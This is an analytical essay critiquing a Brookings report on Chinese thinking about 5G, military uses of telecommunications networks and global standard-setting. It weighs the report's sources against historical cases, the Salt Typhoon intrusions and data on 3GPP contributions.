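The writers probably copied from one another or from a common source. Doshi and colleagues treat a text as more authoritative when its argument echoes other Chinese writing, but a passage copied from journal to journal should count as one source rather than as agreement among independent writers.

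Sun, an adviser to the Chinese Society of Automation, makes the most dramatic prediction, that 5G could settle a war before the fighting starts. In the quoted lines, Sun does not explain how or say that the enemy would be using Chinese equipment.

Long Zaiye, a researcher at a forum on military-civil fusion in cyberspace, was more specific and more alarming in 2017, describing "dragnet-style" reconnaissance of networked targets worldwide, closer inspection of hostile countries, and a permanent ability to destroy selected targets. The passage is plainly about offense, but it describes finding and attacking targets over networks in general and does not mention selling 5G.

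Other quotations in the chapter express fear of foreign networks. Liu Honglin, of the party school in Shanghai, warned in 2011 that Western countries were using information technology for "cultural penetration" and "ideological infiltration". Doshi and his co-authors infer that a government that believes this may be tempted to do the same to others, but Liu was asking how the party could protect its ideology.

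### Comparison with other armed forces

Western and Taiwanese military researchers were also interested in 5G. *Potential of 5G technologies for military application* (Bastos, Capela and Koprulu, 2020), a working paper from NATO's communications agency, called 5G a "paradigm shift" in mobile standards. In *運用 5G 行動網路以強化國軍通信骨幹系統效能之研究*, 李 and 高 (2022) of Taiwan's National Defense University proposed 5G as a backup for the military's main communications system, which had too little bandwidth and used discontinued parts. Their proposal resembles Wang's, even though China's army is the one Taiwan expects to fight. Unlike Wang, they stress dedicated networks, which are less likely to suffer from congestion on public ones.

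China Mobile, another state-owned commercial operator, and the People's Liberation Army have since built a battlefield 5G system for difficult terrain that can connect up to 10,000 military robots within three kilometers, according to Army Recognition's *China Unveils First Military 5G System Capable of Operating in Complex Terrains*. The academy's researchers were therefore describing something the military wanted. But equipment made for the army is quite different from a civilian network in a foreign country.

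De La Bruyère gave a better example of dual use at the launch event when she discussed BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. She said military bodies largely run it, while companies in China and elsewhere build commercial services on it. BeiDou's foreign users therefore depend on a Chinese military system. Many of them also depend on GPS, which the American military runs, so dual use alone doesn't distinguish China from the United States.

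### Unofficial texts as evidence of strategy

Doshi and colleagues put their most important caveat in endnote 71, where they write that their unofficial sources reflect "prevalent thinking in Chinese analytical circles" and are not "official mandates or strategies issued by the Chinese government". The caveat belongs in the main text, where they discuss what Beijing might think.

Doshi and his co-authors had good reasons to use unofficial texts, since senior officials are unlikely to discuss the military uses of 5G in public, let alone announce a plan to exploit foreign networks. But if officials would stay silent whether or not such a plan existed, their silence isn't evidence that it does, and the claim rests entirely on the unofficial texts.

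A more authoritative text is the 2017 *Qiushi* article on the cyber great power slogan, which Triolo and Webster trusted because its authors worked for a regulator set up under Xi and the journal has a special status in the party. They divide the strategy it describes into four parts: controlling online content, securing networks, developing domestic technology, and gaining a larger role in building and governing the global internet. The last part would cover Huawei's sales abroad, but the list does not include military use of foreign networks.

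Cheng and Zeng (2023), in *"Digital Silk Road" as a Slogan Instead of a Grand Strategy*, offer another reason for caution about company authors. Many Western analysts treat the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of the Belt and Road, as a top-down plan. Cheng and Zeng argue that it began as a vague phrase that companies filled with their own projects. The original Belt and Road favored state-owned builders of railways and ports, so private technology firms were eager for a version that included them. A firm that praises the slogan is making a political gesture while still mostly pursuing its own interests.

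Duan's call for military orders fits this account well, and Wang's article for investors may too. The Academy of Military Science fits it less well, because its researchers work for the military and have no 5G equipment to sell. China Mobile's joint work with the army also shows that military-civil fusion is more than a phrase. A company that adopts state slogans for profit may still do what the state asks in a crisis. Cheng and Zeng weaken the claim that there is a master plan more than they weaken the case for caution about a supplier.

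More broadly, scholars dispute whether anyone can learn China's intentions from its texts. In *What Does China Want?*, Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) used 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches to argue that China is a status quo power, more concerned with its own stability than with replacing the United States. They relied on top-level sources such as *People's Daily* and *Qiushi*, and tracked phrases including "struggle" and "no intention to replace the United States". They argue against Doshi, among others, for his book *The Long Game* (2021), in which he contends that China wants to displace American leadership.

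Their most awkward finding for the "two voices" theory is that China tells its own people it is peaceful, even in primary schools. Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter post defending the article, asks why analysts should believe hawkish domestic statements but treat peaceful ones as lies. The question is fair to put to Doshi and colleagues, who mostly select domestic texts about competition and danger. They can't simply answer that domestic statements are more honest, because that would apply to the peaceful ones too.

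Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, replied that the data show only what China says it wants. Even what it wants its citizens to believe may differ from what its leaders believe. The objection applies equally to the 2021 report, whose domestic sources are also public. In another letter in the same exchange (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026, *Correspondence*), Ghiselli and Hall argue that counting mentions of "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing uses to attack it. Counting "cyber great power" in spokespersons' remarks has the same weakness, since the Foreign Ministry sometimes writes "cyber development" instead.

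In *We want to know what China wants*, an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, the political scientist Minran Liu says that a letter by Doshi accuses Kang and his co-authors of choosing evidence selectively and treating a lack of evidence as proof. Liu thinks the criticism is important but asks those who believe China seeks dominance what would change their minds. Doshi and colleagues never answer that question about 5G. A useful answer would name evidence other than more essays, such as hidden access in exported equipment or an order to a Chinese supplier to disrupt a customer's network.

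Doshi had a similar argument with Zichen Wang, who writes Pekingnology, about a story of a Tesla losing power on a Chinese highway. Doshi thought the story's spread across Chinese websites was consistent with the government turning against Tesla. Wang replied in Pekingnology's *When "State Influence" Becomes a Shortcut* that Chinese sites constantly repost one another, so state influence should be investigated rather than assumed. Doshi also pointed to new car regulations that hurt Tesla, which was a better argument because it relied on government action. Similarly, a journal's link to a ministry or the army makes its articles on 5G worth reading, but does not make every one of them policy.

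### The historical case for caution

Doshi and Kevin McGuiness make a different argument in their companion report on great powers and telecommunications since 1840. They argue that powerful states have repeatedly exploited their position in communications networks, whatever they promised beforehand. If that is right, a buyer can worry about Huawei without deciding whether Chinese diplomats are sincere. As O'Hanlon pointed out at the launch, many of the examples involve Britain and the United States, so the argument does not depend on China being unusually malevolent.

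Brookings' *Huawei meets history* uses Britain's telegraph cables as its leading case. Over six decades, Britain drew other countries onto its network, sometimes giving up fees to attract their cables, while reducing its own dependence on foreign lines. It came to control more than half the world's cable traffic. British companies declared themselves neutral but deferred to their government when tensions rose. When the First World War began, Britain cut Germany's cables and forced its messages onto lines Britain could monitor. This led to the discovery of the Zimmermann telegram, Germany's secret offer of an alliance to Mexico, which helped bring the United States into the war.

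The British case supports one of the 2021 report's central worries better than the military 5G articles do, because Britain turned commercial networks against the countries that relied on them. The comparison with Huawei is imperfect because Britain controlled the lines themselves, whereas Huawei often sells equipment to local operators who run the network. A supplier may still gain access through maintenance and software updates, but how much depends on the contract and the operator's precautions. The history also gives countries a reason to distrust American suppliers, as Hua and Zhao were telling them.

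A Cold War case shows that a state doesn't need to own or supply a network to spy on it. The Soviet Union left an underwater telephone line unencrypted because it thought the United States couldn't reach the line, but American forces tapped it.

### Salt Typhoon

Hackers linked to the Chinese state did something similar on a much larger scale in the campaign known as Salt Typhoon. In November 2024 the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said the hackers had broken into several American telecommunications companies, stolen customers' call records, and gained access to the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information that American law enforcement had requested under court orders. In August 2025, agencies from the United States and a dozen other countries described a worldwide campaign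 and linked it to Chinese companies that served China's military and intelligence services. Beijing denies involvement.

Compared with any of the journal articles, these findings are stronger evidence that the Chinese state wants access to foreign telecommunications networks and will act to get it. They also make it harder to defend Hua's "lame excuse" as a description of Western security concerns in general. But they concern espionage and do not show that China planned to use 5G networks abroad to support its forces in a war.

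The hackers did not need Chinese-made equipment. The 2025 advisory listed known flaws in routers and security products from American companies, including Cisco. The largest American operators did not rely on Huawei for their networks, but the hackers got in anyway. A government choosing a supplier could conclude that Huawei's nationality matters less than basic security, or that a state so determined to break in should not also be given a supplier's access.

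## Technical standards as a source of power

Doshi and colleagues end their report with the technical standards that networks everywhere follow, a less direct source of influence than spying or sabotage. They argue that Beijing presents standard-setting to foreigners as cooperation, while Chinese officials and companies describe it to each other as a contest for power over future technology and the world order.

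Companies do most of the work on mobile standards through 3GPP, a partnership of seven standards organizations. It has produced the 3G, 4G and 5G standards since 1998, and more than 850 companies and other organizations may propose specifications, according to *6G* (2024), a technical overview. Engineers debate the proposals in working groups and choose among them by consensus. 3GPP then issues the results in packages called releases, six of which cover 5G.

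A company gains when other companies adopt its technology as a standard. If it holds a standard-essential patent, one that anyone following the standard must use, it can usually charge them royalties. Baron and Kanevskaia, in *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, add that a specification may suit one company's products better than its rivals'. Chinese companies long paid royalties on such patents held by foreign companies, which helps explain why Beijing cares about standards.

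Doshi and colleagues quote Foreign Ministry spokesperson Zhao Lijian as an example of Beijing's message to foreign audiences. In September 2020, Zhao presented China's Global Data Security Initiative as a "blueprint for formulating global standards" and spoke of "mutual respect and shared governance". For the domestic message, they quote a 2015 provincial newspaper article by Guo Zhanheng, a party policy official in Zhejiang province. Guo wrote that standards were "the commanding heights, discourse power, and the power to control", and added a saying that whoever obtains the standards gains the world.

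Zhao's initiative concerned rules for data security, while Guo was writing about industrial standards in general. Zhao's wording is also less modest than it appears, because a country that offers the blueprint is asking to lead.

The report's other example of the outward voice is a 2016 article in the party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, that recommends "win-win cooperation" between China and the United States. But the article may have been aimed at Chinese readers, because the endnote gives a Chinese title containing the slogan "cyber great power".

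Doshi and his co-authors close their list of main findings with Guo's saying, but they admit in an endnote that it is common in Chinese corporate and policy discussions. Another line Guo quotes, which ranks companies that sell standards above those that sell brands or products, is also common. In business, it simply means that licensing technology others need pays better than making goods. Guo's article shows that a provincial official thought standards valuable, but it is weak evidence of a national plan to dominate them.

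### What Xi meant by "discourse power"

The chapter on standards opens with a line from Xi's April 2016 speech, in which he says the great powers' contest over cybersecurity is one of "ideas and discourse power" as well as technology. Discourse power is the ability to get others to accept one's ideas, terms and rules. In their main findings, Doshi and colleagues apply the line to "cyber security and telecommunications", although Xi mentioned only cybersecurity. They take it to refer to "internet governance and standards".

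In DigiChina's translation, Xi's next sentence is only about governance. He says that China has proposed principles for governing the global internet and that most countries have praised its call to respect "cyber sovereignty", the idea that each state should control the internet within its borders. Xi mentions standards elsewhere in the speech, once as something Chinese companies should coordinate on and once in connection with protecting networks. He does not describe a struggle for global influence in either place.

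Doshi and colleagues blur the same distinction, between internet governance and technical standards, elsewhere in the chapter. They quote Xi's call in October 2016 for more "rule-making power in cyberspace". To show that Chinese writers do not see standard-setting as collaborative, they cite a director at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who predicted that all countries would accept Xi's principles. But the director was discussing "internet governance", which governments argue over as a matter of law and sovereignty. Engineers, mostly from companies, set technical standards such as how a phone connects to a base station. A government that wants more say over internet governance probably also wants more say over technical standards, but it needs different means to get it.

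### From a single standard to the world order

Doshi and his co-authors argue that the Chinese state organizes the work on standards, and that the contest over 5G is winner-take-all because 5G has a single global standard. They expect 5G to shape later technologies, so they conclude that whoever sets the standard will shape the international order.

Statements by executives at state-owned telecommunications companies are good evidence that the state is involved. Zhao Dachun, a deputy general manager of China Mobile, said in 2018 that the government would carry out "top-level design" for 5G, including its standards. Tong Guohua, who headed another state-owned group, promised that year to follow Xi's instructions and focus on 5G standards. These statements are weaker evidence about Huawei, which is not state-owned and submits far more proposals to 3GPP than any other Chinese company.

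The claim about a single winner relies partly on Miao Wei, then minister of industry and information technology, who said in 2020 that there had been three global standards for 3G and two for 4G, but only one for 5G. Doshi and colleagues treat this as an endorsement of the phrase "winner-take all", which a Shenzhen newspaper had used in 2019. In the quoted sentence, Miao only counts standards. Baron and Kanevskaia explain that China had promoted its own alternatives for 3G and 4G, partly to depend less on foreign technology, and later encouraged its companies to work on international standards instead. China's decision to join a common standard is therefore one reason that 5G has only one.

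A common standard can include technology from many companies. IEEE ComSoc's *ABI Research* (2023), a blog post from an engineering society, lists the companies that made the most proposals, or "contributions", to 5G in 3GPP:

| Company | Home country | Approved contributions | Total contributions | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | China | 15,266 | 43,753 | 35% |
| Ericsson | Sweden | 11,601 | 36,375 | 32% |
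| Nokia | Finland | 7,553 | 23,112 | 33% |
| Qualcomm | United States | 5,523 | 18,471 | 30% |
| Samsung | South Korea | 3,548 | 16,464 | 22% |
| ZTE | China | 3,415 | 15,291 | 22% |

Huawei led, but Ericsson and Nokia together had slightly more approved contributions than Huawei and ZTE. Six companies, including these four, made 54 percent of all written contributions between 2016 and October 2023, according to the business news site PYMNTS (2024). A small correction counts as much as a major invention, so these figures measure effort better than influence. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that standard-setting is a contest with only one winner.

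At the launch event, Kevin McGuiness gave a historical example to show the power of standard-setting, but it also undercuts the winner-take-all claim, because Britain's power in radio came from the lack of a common standard. According to the Brookings transcript, he said that before the First World War the British Marconi company's radio systems would not communicate with rival systems, and that other countries tried to set standards together to break the British monopoly.

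The report's main figure on patents comes from Duan Weilun of Datang Telecom, who wrote that Chinese companies had filed 34 percent of applications for 5G standard-essential patents by April 2019, the largest share of any country. But a patent office may reject an application. Companies also generally decide for themselves which of their patents to declare essential, and a court may find that a phone can follow the standard without using the invention.

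SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization, ranks Huawei first in applications for these patents, followed by Samsung, ZTE, LG, Nokia, Ericsson and Qualcomm. It also reports warnings from some researchers that patent counts are an inaccurate measure and that Huawei's standards work is part of its strategy to win market share.

Duan wrote that China had entered the "first camp" in 5G and that its companies had worked with foreign ones on a "global unified 5G standard". Doshi and colleagues quote this account of cooperation only a page after writing that domestic Chinese discourse does not suggest a collaborative process.

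The third step is partly plausible. Zhao Dachun and Tong both expected 5G to support new industries, such as connected factories, and a company with a lead in 5G may find it easier to sell to them. But other organizations write many of the standards those industries need, and success in 3GPP does not give a company control over their work. Mueller and Yoo explain in *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda* that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains the core internet protocols, while other bodies handle Wi-Fi and the web.

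Doshi and his co-authors support this step with a 2010 article by Chen Baoguo, a researcher at a government institute, who predicted that people would control the physical world through networks. Chen was writing about the "Internet of Things", meaning everyday objects with network connections, nearly a decade before commercial 5G. The quoted passage does not mention mobile standards.

The last step of the argument, from standards to the international order, relies heavily on a two-page article by Xu Zhengzhong. Xu writes that in the internet era, those who have discourse power and can make the rules are able to "lead the future order". Doshi and colleagues quote the article twice without naming Xu in the main text. They attribute it to *Party & Government Forum* early in the report and to *Chinese Cadres Tribune* near the end. Endnotes 31 and 125 give the same author and Chinese title. Endnote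 31 gives the journal's Chinese name as 中国党政干部论坛, which either English name could translate.

This is almost certainly one article counted twice. The translations differ slightly, with China able to "go ahead" in one and "leap ahead" in the other, which makes it look as if two party journals had made the same argument. Xu headed the party's propaganda department in Hubei province, which gives his opinion some weight. But his article's title is about governing cyberspace, and in the quoted lines he does not claim that 5G technical standards would decide the future order.

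### How Chinese companies behave in standards bodies

Meeting records are a better test of Chinese influence than essays are. Baron and Kanevskaia studied attendance and chair appointments at 3GPP, the IETF and the group that writes Wi-Fi standards. Chinese participation had grown, but Western participants were still a clear majority in all three. Chinese participants also made up a smaller share of working-group chairs than of attendees.

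Huawei is the exception. Baron and Kanevskaia found that it had more attendees than any other company in each of the three bodies, which no company had managed before. Like other large companies, it held a disproportionate share of the chairs. It had also recruited far more people with experience of standards work than its competitors had, and because such experience is the best predictor of becoming a chair, its influence is likely to grow.

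SESEC, citing Huawei's own data, also ranks the company first in 5G security proposals at 3GPP, with 385 in 2019 and 253 in 2020. But proposals can fail, and a chair who steers a discussion still needs other companies to agree.

Chinese companies' numbers would matter more if they acted as a bloc, but a 2016 dispute suggests that they did not always do so. 3GPP had to choose a method of channel coding, which lets a receiver correct errors in a noisy signal. Huawei backed polar codes, but Lenovo, another Chinese company, supported the more established LDPC at two meetings. Many other Chinese companies did the same, Lenovo vice president Huang Ying said in China Policy's *global 5G standards*. 3GPP eventually compromised by using both. Huang was responding to online reports that Lenovo's choice had helped foreign technology win. Such public pressure could make Chinese companies more willing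 to vote together.

CircleID's *China* (2018), a commentary on an internet-industry website, argues that power in 3GPP had already shifted because China's mobile operators bought so much equipment that Nokia and Ericsson did not dare oppose them. It quotes a Chinese report that put China's voting power at over 23 percent. Huang said that a proposal needed more than 71 percent of the vote, so a united Chinese bloc of that size could not have passed or blocked a proposal alone, though it would have needed few allies to block one. The commentator had seen no evidence that Chinese influence had made the standards better or worse.

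Carnegie Endowment (2021) examined comments that 15 American private-sector organizations, most of them industry associations, sent to a US government study. Most of the organizations did not think China was breaking or manipulating the rules of international standards bodies, though American companies had reason to complain if it was. They did think the way China mobilized its companies threatened American competitiveness. ITIF (2021), a report from a Washington technology think tank, found that governance at these bodies was generally working well but accused China of increasingly using unfair practices. It also discussed allegations that Chinese representatives voted as a bloc.

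Research on 3GPP points to growing Chinese influence within the existing system. For *The 'China' question in mobile Internet standard-making*, Nanni (2021) interviewed experts, including engineers who write the standards. He concluded that Chinese companies and officials became more involved as China grew stronger, without necessarily trying to change the rules. Interviewees may be reluctant to criticize colleagues or customers, but his conclusion fits the attendance data. In *Acceptance of Chinese latecomers' technological contributions in international ICT standardization*, Schott and Schaefer (2023) note that many Chinese organizations have had limited success with their proposals.

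*Interrogating the standardisation of surveillance in 5G amid US–China competition* (2024) uses software to collect and search 3GPP documents on "lawful interception", the built-in functions that let police and intelligence agencies monitor communications. European and American governments helped write these standards but the Chinese government did not, although the Brookings report's theory might lead one to expect the Chinese state to be most active in surveillance. Beijing might have relied on companies to represent it, or may not need 3GPP's help to monitor networks at home.

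### Huawei's "New IP" proposal

Mueller and Yoo examine a case in which Huawei did try to replace the Internet Protocol, the basic standard that defines how the internet addresses and packages data. In September 2019 the Chinese company proposed work on the replacement, called "New IP", at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency where governments have more power than they do at the IETF. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2020 that New IP would include tracking features and a "shut up command" to block communications. Several governments objected, and the proposal failed.

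Many Western critics saw New IP as an attempt to spread Chinese-style censorship. Mueller and Yoo compared Huawei's proposal with China's existing internet controls, including licensing, state-controlled connections and real-name registration, and concluded that China did not need a new protocol to censor and monitor effectively. The proposed features also matched the networks that Chinese industrial policy called for and would have served Huawei's financial interests, so Mueller and Yoo found an economic motive equally plausible.

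A single failed proposal cannot establish Beijing's motives, and a company may want both profit and the government's approval. Mueller and Yoo's conclusion challenges the Brookings report less than it challenges critics who saw a plan to export censorship, because Doshi and colleagues also think industrial policy drives China's work on standards. But the case counts against the idea that setting standards brings control, because even ITU-approved standards are voluntary, and Huawei could not persuade enough governments to start work on the one it proposed.

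### China Standards 2035 and the move to 6G

Doshi and colleagues also cite China Standards 2035, a project that the Chinese Academy of Engineering led from March 2018. They explain that it was a two-year research phase, followed in January 2020 by another research project, on a national standardization strategy. China Standards 2035 had therefore already ended when their report came out. Western writers often describe it less carefully, as a master plan, and ITIF called it an "official" one.

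China kept the project's target year after the project ended. *China's rise as a standards power*, from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, describes a goal of making China's standards system internationally compatible by 2035 while keeping "Chinese characteristics". China wants to develop national and international standards together, so that each can contribute to the other. A state agency sets the strategy and approves projects. Gong and Zhang give companies a larger role, arguing that China has moved from a government-led system to a public-private partnership in line with international practice. The two accounts are compatible if the state chooses priorities and companies do most of the technical work, which is how 5G seems to have developed in China.

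Companies compete over standards again with each new generation of mobile technology. 3GPP planned to start studying 6G in Release 20, with work expected to begin in 2025, according to *6G*. At the study stage, members explore possible features without committing to any. Huawei has more experience with this process than it had at the start of 5G, but its rivals can again propose their own technology, so its lead in 5G does not guarantee one in 6G.

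### What the authors recommended

The report makes no policy recommendations, but its authors offered some at the launch in April 2021. De La Bruyère wanted a US industrial policy that would cover basic inputs such as chips, sensors and industrial materials as well as "flashy, shiny" products, and allies would help to source them. She said that Americans had long treated standards as a collaborative matter and now had to compete for them. The United States would need its allies in order to match China's scale, and its government would have to work more closely with companies.

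ITIF was warier of government involvement. It favored removing barriers to American participation and extending a research tax credit to spending on standards work. But it warned that if governments chose the priorities, they might lock in inferior technology and encourage more unfair tactics. The businesses in the Carnegie Endowment's review would also rather have barriers lowered than new rules added. Mueller and Yoo feared that opposing Chinese proposals for political reasons would damage the system that had made the internet successful. If Western governments organized their companies into a bloc, they would also find it harder to object when Beijing did the same.

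Picarsic put less weight on inventions and patents. He said the rewards might go to whoever could deploy technology fastest and at scale, so Washington should also pay attention to base stations, trial sites and national networks. This is hard to reconcile with the report's claim that setting the 5G standard is decisive, since a country could do well in 3GPP and still fall behind in building networks.

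De La Bruyère also wanted the United States and its allies to fund alternatives to Huawei abroad, not just block it at home. She said an African government looking for a cheap 5G network had no other choice. That was an overstatement, since Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung also sold 5G equipment, but they are little help to a government that cannot afford them. However one reads Chinese journals, cheaper options would be useful, because a government that can choose between suppliers can bargain over price and security and replace a supplier that proves untrustworthy.
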